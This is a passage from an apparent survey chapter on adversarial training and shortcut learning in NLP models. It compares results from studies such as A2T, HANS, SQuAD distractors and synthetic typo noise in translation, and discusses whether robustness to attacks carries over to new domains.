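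| Model | Follows the shortcut when cues disagree | Random flips | Accuracy, training environment | Accuracy, reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 5% | 84.2% | 26.6% |
| After, less reliance | 70% | 2% | 85.5% | 31.8% |
| After, equal reliance | 80% | 3% | 85.7% | 25.6% |
| After, greater reliance | 90% | 4% | 85.9% | 19.6% |

All three outcomes would show a gain of 1.3 to 1.7 points on a standard benchmark, much like the gains on MNLI. A researcher who chose among the three models by their scores on test data like the training data would pick the one that relies most on the shortcut.

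## Comparisons under attack and in new domains

Researchers who don't know which shortcuts a model uses can still attack it with edited texts or test it on the same task with texts from another source. Yoo and Qi did both with A2T, the synonym-swapping method described earlier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, using three random seeds for each model. They compared A2T with a variant that takes its substitutes from a masked language model, and with two kinds of ordinary data augmentation. Back-translation translates a text into German and back into English, while SSMBA hides some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps. Each augmentation method added about as many new texts as A2T did.

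### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table gives attack success rates on 1,000 test texts for BERT after ordinary training and after A2T. The BAE attack takes its substitute words from BERT, PWWS from the dictionary WordNet, and PSO from HowNet, a database of word meanings.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, the attack used in training | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
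| A2T with masked-language-model substitutes | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

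On IMDB, much of the protection carried over to the five attacks not used in training, whose success rates fell by an average of 18 points. On the other three datasets, they fell by an average of only 2 to 5 points. The gap between A2T's own attack and the others was largest on SNLI, where its success rate fell by 38 points and theirs by about 2. Some of the remaining successes, especially TextFooler's, may come from edits that changed the correct label.

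Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on edited texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it classified 94% of the TextFooler examples correctly, but a new TextFooler attack on it still succeeded 66% of the time. An attack stops as soon as a text crosses the decision boundary of the model under attack, and another model's boundary lies in a slightly different place. A second BERT with ordinary training might therefore also classify many of these examples correctly, but the comparison did not include one.

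These attacks might in principle change shortcuts, the features a model has wrongly learned to rely on. Li and colleagues argue that gradient-guided attacks tend to do this because the gradient points to those features. A2T ranks words by gradient. If its edits often disabled shortcuts, a model trained on the edited text should do better on text from other sources.

### Accuracy on other datasets

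The accuracies below are for models tested on a dataset other than the one they trained on.

| Trained on → tested on | BERT, ordinary | BERT, A2T | BERT, masked-language-model variant | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, masked-language-model variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → Yelp | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% | 94.09% | 94.41% | 94.48% |
| MR → Yelp | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% | 93.42% | 93.45% | 92.93% |
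| Yelp → IMDB | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% | 91.94% | 91.86% | 90.44% |
| SNLI → MNLI | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% | 77.66% | 77.88% | 74.82% |

A2T raised accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, but the gains were so small that BERT's drop on MR cancels them, and the average change is 0.01 points. A2T also closed little of the gap to models trained on the target dataset. On Yelp, a BERT trained on that dataset scored 96.34%, 4.2 points above the IMDB-trained one, and A2T recovered 0.4 of those points. On MNLI, a BERT trained on that dataset reaches about 84.5%, 11 points above the SNLI-trained one, and A2T recovered less than half a point.

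Accuracy on familiar data also rose in six of eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so general regularisation could account for most of the cross-domain gains. The exception is SNLI, where A2T lowered familiar accuracy by 0.13 points for BERT and 0.40 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on MNLI rose. Weaker reliance on a shortcut could explain that pattern, but so could chance, and Yoo and Qi do not report how much results varied between runs.

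The masked-language-model variant lowered accuracy on familiar data in all eight cases and cross-domain accuracy in seven. Accuracy on familiar data fell most on SNLI, from 90.29% to 87.87% for BERT and from 91.56% to 88.56% for RoBERTa. The likely cause is that, as noted earlier, a masked language model often proposes fluent words that change the correct label. The same training cut the success rate of the variant's own attack on SNLI from 77.9% to 37.1%, but some of that apparent robustness probably comes from the trained model keeping its prediction even when the meaning has really changed.

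### A comparison with the opposite result

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) repeats part of this comparison on BERT and adds two embedding-space methods. Both search with projected gradient descent, but one keeps the original label while the other trains with a consistency loss. The attack columns average the success rates of TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO.

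| Training | IMDB | IMDB → Yelp | Attack success, IMDB | MR | MR → Yelp | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 87.06% | 62.0% |
| A2T | 92.59% | 89.97% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 83.62% | 56.1% |
| A2T, masked-language-model variant | 92.70% | 89.15% | 49.2% | 83.90% | 81.79% | 57.2% |
| SSMBA | 93.49% | 91.17% | 61.0% | 85.24% | 87.72% | 60.3% |
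| Back-translation | 93.44% | 91.50% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 87.77% | 56.5% |
| Embedding shifts, original label | 93.80% | 92.11% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 88.16% | 60.5% |
| Embedding shifts, consistency loss | 93.24% | 92.09% | 71.4% | 86.49% | 81.80% | 61.5% |

A2T training lowered IMDB-to-Yelp accuracy by 1.3 points, whereas Yoo and Qi had found a gain of 0.4. The results may differ because the training hardly worked as a defence here. It reduced the success rate of the A2T attack on IMDB from 59.5% to 51.1%, a relative fall of 14%, compared with 70% in the earlier study. The success rate of the TextFooler attack rose from 80.6% to 86.5%.

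Model size probably isn't the reason. Altinisik and colleagues describe their model as BERT-small, but its ordinary IMDB accuracy is within half a point of Yoo and Qi's BERT. The number of attacks was probably also similar. A2T took about 1,600 minutes on IMDB, compared with 79 for ordinary training, and needed about six seconds per adversarial example. The extra time would be enough to generate about 15,000 examples, or nearly four rounds of 20% of a 20,000-review training set.

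The quality of the edits is a more likely explanation. Against ordinary BERT models, the A2T attack succeeded on 59.5% of IMDB texts in the later study and 42.9% in the earlier one. TextFooler did slightly worse against the later model, so that model was not simply easier to fool. Looser constraints on A2T's edits would explain its higher success rate. They would also lower accuracy by putting more wrong labels into the training data. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to edits that did not preserve the meaning. But looser edits don't explain why training on an attack gave so little protection against it, so the conflict remains unresolved.

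Chance may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. The two ordinary BERTs trained on MR differ by 3.5 points on Yelp, which is more than nearly every disputed effect. The studies do agree that A2T made BERT worse in that test, by 2.2 and 3.4 points. MR extracts are short, so a single bad substitution is more likely to remove the word that conveys the sentiment than it would be in a long review.

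Among the other methods, better resistance to attack did not always come with better accuracy on new data. Back-translation, which uses no adversarial search, was the best defence on IMDB. It cut TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 45.9%, but raised Yelp accuracy by only 0.3 points. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that long reviews yield more varied translations, which fits the smaller benefit on MR. Embedding-space training with the original label gave the highest Yelp accuracy, but on IMDB TextFooler's success rate rose to 94.7% and PSO's rose from 46.4% to 66.2%, while A2T's and BAE's fell.

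With the consistency loss, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on MR and fell by 5.3 on Yelp. A researcher who looked only at the MR score would have adopted this model. A calculation by Altinisik and colleagues for a linear model with one feature suggests why such a penalty cannot be relied on to pick out shortcuts. Without it, the best weight is

*θ* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²,

and a fixed shift *δ* changes this to

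*θ* = Σ*xy* / Σ(*x*² + *δ*²).

If *δ*² is a quarter of the average *x*², the weight shrinks by a fifth. The shrinkage depends on the feature's size, not on whether it is a core cue. But the penalty caused no such fall on IMDB, so the fall on MR may be specific to that dataset or run.

### Meaning-preserving edits in translation

In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) tested more directly whether edits that change the meaning reduce accuracy. They trained models to translate French, German and Czech into English, and at each training step used gradients to choose three words to replace. An unconstrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary. In the French for "If only I could build my muscle this fast", it replaced "aussi" with "etc". A constrained attack, which mostly swapped letters inside a word, changed "aussi"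 to "asusi". Both attacks kept the original English translation as the target.

The scores below use chrF, which measures how much the short character sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of the score lost when the letter-swap attack changes the test sentences. Each cell lists results for Czech, German and French, in that order.

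| Training sentences | Score on clean text | Loss under letter-swap attack |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 44.2 / 49.3 / 55.7 | 24.1% / 24.9% / 23.6% |
| Unconstrained edits only | 41.4 / 46.2 / 53.4 | 26.0% / 26.2% / 25.7% |
| Letter swaps only | 43.7 / 48.9 / 55.6 | 16.5% / 17.2% / 15.7% |
| Originals and unconstrained edits | 43.7 / 48.6 / 55.6 | 26.5% / 27.3% / 24.9% |
| Originals and letter swaps | 44.6 / 49.1 / 55.9 | 20.4% / 20.2% / 16.1% |

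Training on unconstrained edits alone lowered scores on clean text by 2.3 to 3.2 points, while training on letter swaps alone lowered them by at most half a point. Adding the original texts, with equal weight, recovered most of the loss. These results support the explanation for the masked-language-model variant's losses and suggest that original texts offset some of the damage from badly edited copies.

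The protection is less impressive given that the letter-swap model was tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on. The swaps also produced words outside the model's vocabulary, all of which a word-based model represents with a single "unknown" symbol. Michel and colleagues compare training on edited sentences alone to word dropout, which hides random words. The model may have learned to translate sentences with missing words more than to read misspellings.

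### From artificial typos to real ones

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether training on artificial errors helps a translation model handle errors that people actually make. They inserted real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays into test sentences. The model built its word representations from characters, so it could process unfamiliar spellings. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases with a reference translation.

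On French, a model trained on clean text scored 42.5 on clean sentences, 17.4 on natural errors and 1.7 on words with fully scrambled letters. Training on scrambled words raised the last score to 39.7, almost the level for clean text, but left the score on natural errors at 16.6. Training on a mix of scrambled words and keyboard typos brought the natural-error score to 18.7. Only training on natural errors raised it substantially, to 36.0, but this lowered the score on clean text to 28.8. Part of the gain on natural errors came from familiarity with the misspellings, because the training and test sentences drew them from the same lists.

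Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors. About a third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters. Their artificial noise included neither type of error.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) added the missing kind of edit. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance each of having a letter deleted, a letter added, a letter replaced or two letters swapped. The noise changed from epoch to epoch, whereas the earlier study used one fixed noisy copy of the data. At the highest rate of natural errors, the score for German rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the drop caused by the errors. French rose from 11.5 to 19.4 and Czech from 16.6 to 18.9. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point.

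Deletion mattered most. On German, the full mixture without deletion scored 15.0, while deletion alone scored 17.4 and swaps alone 14.0. Other differences between the two studies may also have helped, but this comparison holds them fixed. Training on artificial errors helped with human errors when the artificial ones included the kind of change that people make. Similarly, an edited copy in the worked example removed a shortcut only if the edit changed that shortcut.

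The same training did not reliably improve translation of Reddit posts. The English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, while the French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1. Reddit text differs from edited prose more in its names, new words, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", than in its typos, and single-letter edits don't produce those features. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead describes noise modelled on social media, and reports that it recovered part of the accuracy lost on naturally noisy text.

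### Random edits, filtering and extra data

If the choice of edits matters so much, collecting more varied text might be a better use of effort. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of changing the training data or the training method. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI for NLI, and BERT on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in a passage, for question answering. Augmentation made simple edits, such as synonym replacements and deletions, without checking whether they fooled the model. Debiasing used a model of known or suspected biases to discourage the main model from relying on them. Filtering dropped the 90% of examples that were easiest for simple or partial-input models.

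| Training | NLI, familiar | NLI, other tests | NLI, edited texts | Questions, familiar | Questions, other datasets | Questions, edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 63.8% | 32.9% | 59.5% |
| Extra datasets | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 42.7% | 61.0% |
| Simple edits | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 32.4% | 60.5% |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 64.6% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
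| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% | 49.6% | 21.4% | 47.4% |

For question answering, training on five extra datasets of real text from several environments raised accuracy on new sources by almost ten points, while training on simple edits lowered it by half a point. The two methods were nearly equal on edited questions. For NLI they performed alike, although most of the NLI tests target particular difficulties rather than new domains. On one such test, HANS pairs whose second sentence copies a run of words from the first, ordinary training scored 28.2%, simple edits 32.8% and filtering 46.3%.

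Filtering made the models less accurate in general, including on edited texts, but the edits hurt the filtered models less than the ordinary ones. The filtered NLI model scored 62.6% on clean texts and 64.3% on edited ones, whereas the ordinary model lost ten points to the edits. On questions, the filtered model lost 2.2 points and the ordinary one 4.2. The table therefore supports a milder conclusion than that of Gokhale and colleagues, who hold that filtering badly harms robustness.

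They also argue that resistance to attack and accuracy in new domains go together. As they increased the training data for a handwritten-digit classifier from 10% to 100%, both measures rose. But more data tends to improve a model in most respects, so the correlation does not show that training for one improves the other. They also cite a theorem by Yi and colleagues that models resistant to small perturbations do well on new distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution. Data from a hospital where the boilerplate points to the opposite diagnosis may lie beyond that distance.

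### How different the new domains are

Many of these cross-domain tests use one set of reviews for training and another for testing. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that such tests are too easy. They trained Google's language model T5-large on Amazon reviews, and its scores were similar across review sites, at 90.9% on Amazon, 92.7% on IMDB and 89.3% on Yelp. It scored only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset that includes sentences written to fool models. The tweets and DynaSent have a neutral class, which makes them harder than IMDB, where reviews are only positive or negative, but the Yelp and Amazon data used here have a neutral class too.

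The BOSS benchmark pairs one large training dataset with three dissimilar test datasets for each of five tasks. Of five established methods tested on it, including FreeLB and data augmentation, some helped slightly in particular cases, but none improved significantly on ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB, which had improved results on GLUE, therefore showed no clear advantage under larger shifts. Large language models given a few examples in the prompt did better on the new datasets than smaller fine-tuned models, which did better on familiar data.

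Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of data to see whether accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rises together. It did for sentiment analysis, but for models trained on MNLI, accuracy on the deliberately difficult ANLI examples first fell as MNLI accuracy rose, and recovered only later. So accuracy can rise on familiar data while falling elsewhere, even when nobody edits the training texts.

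### Evidence from inside the models

Small changes in accuracy have several possible explanations, so researchers have also examined what adversarial training does inside a model. BERT condenses each text into one vector, a list of numbers that the final classifier uses. Yoo and Qi measured the distance between the vectors of an original text and its edited copy, and found that A2T reduced the average distance for all six attacks they tested. They attribute the greater robustness to this.

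However, the measurement favours A2T, because the edited texts had all fooled the ordinary BERT. The attacks had therefore selected edits that moved that model's vectors a long way, and almost any other model might show smaller distances on the same texts. Even if the vectors are close, a model could still rely on a shortcut that both texts share, such as a letterhead.

Yoo and Qi also used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by deleting words at random many times and fitting a simple linear model to the results. They then removed the words LIME ranked highest, up to ten of them, and averaged the fall in the model's confidence. A larger fall means that the words LIME ranked highest mattered more to the model's prediction. For BERT, this average rose from 7.78 to 10.74 on IMDB, from 33.43 to 34.25 on MR and from 12.78 to 13.18 on Yelp.

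Yoo and Qi see this as better interpretability, but the score is erratic. On MR, the BERT trained with back-translation scored 0.39, although it was almost as accurate as the ordinary model. RoBERTa's scores were all close to zero or negative, and A2T changed them by less than half a point. The score also rewards dependence on a few words, regardless of which words they are. A model that diagnosed patients from the hospital's name alone would score very well, because deleting the name would sharply reduce its confidence.

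Altinisik and colleagues suspected that embedding-space training improves accuracy by making a model's neurons, the units whose activity makes up its internal representation, more specialised. For each of eight parts of speech, they picked the neurons most strongly associated with it and checked whether the words that most activated those neurons belonged to that part of speech. Their counts add up to 33 matches out of 71 words after ordinary training, 40 of 76 with the consistency loss and 48 of 73 with the original labels.

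The pattern was uneven. With the original labels, matches rose from 2 of 15 to 6 of 10 for adjectives but fell from 5 of 5 to none for past-tense verbs. When a linear model identified parts of speech from the ten highest-ranked neurons alone, its accuracy was 34.2% after ordinary training. Training with the original labels, which produced the more specialised neurons, raised this only to 35.3%, while the consistency loss raised it to 38.6%.

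More importantly, Altinisik and colleagues examined neurons in models trained separately to label parts of speech, not in the sentiment models from the accuracy comparison. They did this because the same word can occur in both positive and negative reviews. The neuron results therefore cannot explain why accuracy on Yelp rose. Even in a sentiment model, a neuron that responds to adjectives could be detecting a core cue such as "boring" or a shortcut such as the name of a genre. To find out which, a researcher would have to change the suspected shortcut while leaving the core cues alone, and see whether the prediction changed.

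### Whether new datasets reveal shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked cross-domain accuracy against a direct measure of shortcut use. They ranked ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD by their accuracy on five other datasets, then by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "who". To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated how much accuracy dropped on the second group.

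They compared the rankings with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, (1 + *τ*)/2 is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut use (*τ*) | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | about 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | about 88% |
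| NewsQA | 0.75 | about 88% |
| SQuAD (familiar data) | 0.70 | about 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | about 63% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | about 55% |

Natural Questions was hardly better than chance at ranking the models, and ordinary SQuAD accuracy was a better guide than either Natural Questions or SearchQA. The choice of dataset matters most at the top of the ranking. NewsQA and Natural Questions both put T5-large first, although its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.65% where shortcuts failed, compared with 3.61% for the model least reliant on shortcuts.

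One possible reason is that the datasets share shortcuts, so a model can do well on new data by using the same cues. To test this, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA. The datasets therefore do share shortcuts, but this doesn't determine which of them makes a good test, since TriviaQA results agreed best with the ranking by shortcut use and SearchQA results were among the worst. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions, such as markers between pieces of text, favors models that happen to handle it well.

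Even the datasets with high correlations may be too coarse for judging adversarial training. The ten models differ in size and design, and a stronger model tends to be both more accurate everywhere and less dependent on shortcuts, which may be why accuracy on familiar SQuAD data correlated so well. The ten models' TriviaQA scores ranged from 37.3% to 48.0%, whereas A2T changed cross-domain accuracy by less than one point in seven of Yoo and Qi's eight comparisons. A dataset that can rank ten very different models may be unable to detect a change in shortcut use when accuracy changes so little.

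## Experiments with known shortcuts

An experimenter can test how training changes a model's reliance on a particular shortcut by planting one in the training data or picking one that others have documented. The experimenter then trains the model on counterexamples, examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label, and tests it both on examples where the shortcut is right and on examples where it is wrong.

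HANS tests whether a model relies on particular heuristics. McCoy and colleagues explain that a model that has adopted one of them answers "entailment" to every pair designed to test that heuristic. Its accuracy is therefore near 100% on the half of these pairs where that answer is correct and near zero on the other half. A model that merely answers "entailment" less often gains accuracy on the second half and loses it on the first, so both scores are needed.

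A model that scores well on both halves may have dropped the shortcut, or it may have found a new cue that identifies the counterexamples. To find out which, the experimenter changes some incidental feature of the counterexamples and tests again.

### A distractor that taught a new shortcut

Jia and Liang ran such a test in 2017, using distractor sentences like the one about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV. These mislead a model that matches words with the question but leave the correct answer unchanged. They used a program to add distractors to the training passages, then trained BiDAF, a 2016 reading-comprehension network, on the original and edited passages together. The scores are F1, the usual SQuAD measure of overlap with the correct answer.

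| Test passages | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end, usual fake answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered 87% of the loss from the familiar distractors but only 12% of the loss from the altered ones. In the training copies, the distractor was always the last sentence, and the program used one fixed fake answer for each type of question, such as "Jeff Dean" when the answer was a person. The altered test put the distractor first and used "Charles Babbage" instead. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. These cues were perfectly reliable in the edited copies and much easier to learn than checking whether a sentence answers the question. The model still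 relied on matching words for every other sentence.

*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) separated the two new cues, using a stronger model and training data in which 20% of the passages were edited. The varied version put the distractor at a random position and drew each fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the same type.

| Training data | Original | Distractor at the end | At the start | At a random place | At the start, new fake answers |
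|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With distractors at the end | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

For the model trained on distractors at the end, moving the distractor to the start lowered the score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the more important cue. A model trained with distractors only at the start scored 79.8 when the distractor came first and 60.2 when it came last. With varied training, neither position nor name identified the distractor, and the score was about the same on all four tests.

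Distractors still lowered the varied model's score by about six or seven points. Wang and Bansal suspected that the model couldn't recognise antonyms, which the program uses to build distractors, so they added input features that flagged synonyms and antonyms. Without edited training passages, the features raised the score on distractors at the end only from 42.5 to 44.6. With varied training, they raised it from 77.0 to 78.9, and the score on original passages recovered to 84.5. The model needed both the synonym and antonym information and counterexamples that made it useful in training. All four tests build distractors in much the same way, so they show that the model relied less on the shortcut for this kind of distractor but leave other kinds untested.

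Embedding-space training helped much less against the same kind of distractor. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports that the standard method improved RoBERTa-base's F1 by about 5%, and a version designed for reading comprehension added about 1%. Small changes to the embeddings of words already in a passage never add a second sentence that could be mistaken for the one with the answer.

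### Word order and the overlap shortcut

In NLI, the corresponding shortcut is word overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced HANS, reports that adding HANS-like examples to the training data improved scores on HANS and on a separate dataset that depends on sentence structure. However, the added examples came from templates much like those used to build HANS.

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) made counterexamples from MNLI sentences. The best method took a sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped its subject and object to get "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair as non-entailment. The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the MNLI training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each size. Accuracy on word-overlap pairs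 whose correct label is non-entailment rose from 28% without the added pairs to 46%, 71% and 73% respectively. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout, so the improvement was not visible on the standard benchmark.

| HANS pairs with full word overlap | "Entailment" is | No added examples | 1,215 inversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Wrong | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | Wrong | 41% | 89% |
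| Relative clause | Wrong | 33% | 83% |
| Passive | Wrong | 1% | 13% |
| Passive | Right | 100% | 67% |
| All overlap pairs | Wrong | 28% | 73% |
| All overlap pairs | Right | 96% | 77% |

The gain came partly from BERT answering "entailment" less often and partly from it getting better at telling when that answer was right. Before the augmentation, BERT answered "entailment" to 96% of the pairs where that was right and 72% of those where it was wrong, a difference of 24 points. Afterwards the figures were 77% and 27%, a difference of 50 points.

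Passives showed the opposite pattern. After augmentation, BERT answered "entailment" to 67% of the passive pairs where that was right and 87% of those where it was wrong. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training represents passives poorly. The results also fit a new shortcut, rejecting any second sentence that reverses the order of the nouns. This rule works for every inversion in the added data but fails on passives. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", which reverses the nouns, while "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", which keeps them in order. The rule can't be all that BERT learned, because accuracy also rose on relative clauses such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", which doesn't entail "The banker called the tourists" even though the nouns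 stay in order.

HANS also tests two narrower heuristics, and the model's reliance on these hardly changed. One is to assume that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The managers near the scientist shouted" would entail "The scientist shouted". Accuracy rose from 5% to 23% on examples where this heuristic gives the wrong answer, but fell from 99% to 85% where it gives the right one. The model had mostly become more reluctant to answer "entailment". The other heuristic is to assume that a sentence entails every clause inside it, and accuracy on examples where it gives the wrong answer rose only from 13% to 18%.

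Min and colleagues also tried edits that keep the label. Turning the second sentence of an MNLI pair into the passive preserves its meaning, so the edited example keeps the original's label. With 101, 405 and 1,215 such examples, accuracy on misleading overlap pairs was 23%, 35% and 54%, against 28% with none. Each figure averages only five runs, and scores vary a great deal between runs, so even the 54% is uncertain. A passive uses nearly the same content words as the active, so these edits barely change the overlap or the label and supply few counterexamples to the overlap shortcut. Inverting the second sentence of an entailed MNLI pair does change the label, and training with those pairs reached 44%. The more successful inversions discarded the original first sentence.

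The baseline also affects how much of the improvement can be attributed to augmentation. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI without augmentation, using two training programs. The model's accuracy on HANS, averaged over the two labels, was 54% with one program and 69% with the other. In Min and colleagues' experiment, the best result was 65%, up from 57%. Longer fine-tuning and larger models also improved accuracy on HANS, with RoBERTa-large reaching 82%. A method that tried to remove superficial features from BERT's output scored at chance on HANS and reduced MNLI accuracy to 56%.

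A decent HANS score doesn't show that the bias is gone. Bhargava and colleagues put typos in 30% of the content words in training examples that BERT and RoBERTa classified with low confidence. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points where the label was "entailment" and fell by 8 to 29 points where it was "contradiction". With these words garbled, the models predicted "entailment" more often, even though the typos had reduced the word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

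### Inoculation with small challenge sets

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) takes models trained on a standard dataset and fine-tunes them on a few examples from a challenge set. If the models then do well on both sets, the paper attributes their earlier failures to a gap in the original data. If neither score changes, it attributes the failures to the model. If the score on the original set falls, the challenge set probably has some peculiarity of its own.

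Two of the challenge sets edit MNLI pairs without changing the label. One adds "and true is true" to the second sentence, and the other adds "and false is not true", which contains a negation word. ESIM, an NLI network older than BERT, needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set, to recover over 90% of the accuracy it had lost to either addition, and it kept its accuracy on MNLI.

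But every test example contained the same added phrase as the training examples. ESIM may have stopped linking negation with contradiction, or it may have learned to ignore that five-word phrase. Ignoring the phrase is easier to learn and would leave the model just as easily misled by "not" in ordinary sentences. Repeating the test with a different tautology would help distinguish these explanations, as moving the distractor did for reading comprehension.

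Two other results from Liu and colleagues support that suspicion. On a challenge set about numbers, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its MNLI accuracy fell substantially. Three simple rules can score over 80% on that set. For example, 35% of its second sentences contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. On Jia and Liang's distractors, 400 examples recovered about 60% of the performance BiDAF had lost but reduced its score on ordinary passages by 7%, probably because the distractor was again always last. Fine-tuning on misspellings helped neither NLI network much.

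Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, deliberately varied the challenge data. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then on sentence pairs built from templates, whose labels depend on the grammatical construction or the numbers. Some templates use verbs such as "lend". For example, "The allies promised to lend Italy some land" entails "The allies promised to lend some land to Italy" but contradicts "The allies promised to lend Italy". These sentences share most of their words, and before the extra training BERT labeled 99.9% of the entailments and 2.3% of the contradictions correctly. Training on up to 4,000 examples raised accuracy on contradictions to about 90%. The improvement carried over to verbs absent from the examples, but less well from simple sentences to long, complex ones.

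What BERT learned about numbers transferred much less well. After 10,000 examples, it seemed to have learned that "more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years". Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on that range, but on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 it scored below 70% even after 20,000 examples, and more data no longer helped. Testing only on the training range would have missed this failure. Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT memorised pairs of numbers, which is plausible because a range of 20 numbers has only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times.

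*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar drop in ordinary performance on table reasoning. After RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on 100 to 300 altered examples, including some with counterfactual facts, its scores rose on the altered tests and fell on the original ones.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

These experiments added far less data, relative to the originals, than the theoretical example, which needed one edited copy for every eight originals to stop the shortcut from outweighing the core cue. One reason is that MNLI already contains some counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 non-entailments in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, about 0.2% of the training set.

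To see whether these examples mattered, they removed non-entailments from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. After 6.4% was removed, most pre-trained models scored near chance on HANS, no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. Pre-training therefore helped the models learn from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples.

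The number of examples required depends on how hard the core cue is to learn. Tu and colleagues compared HANS with PAWS, a set of question pairs that contain the same words but often mean different things, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" When they trained models directly on each set, every model soon reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with almost 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are about twice as long as those in HANS and have a more complex structure.

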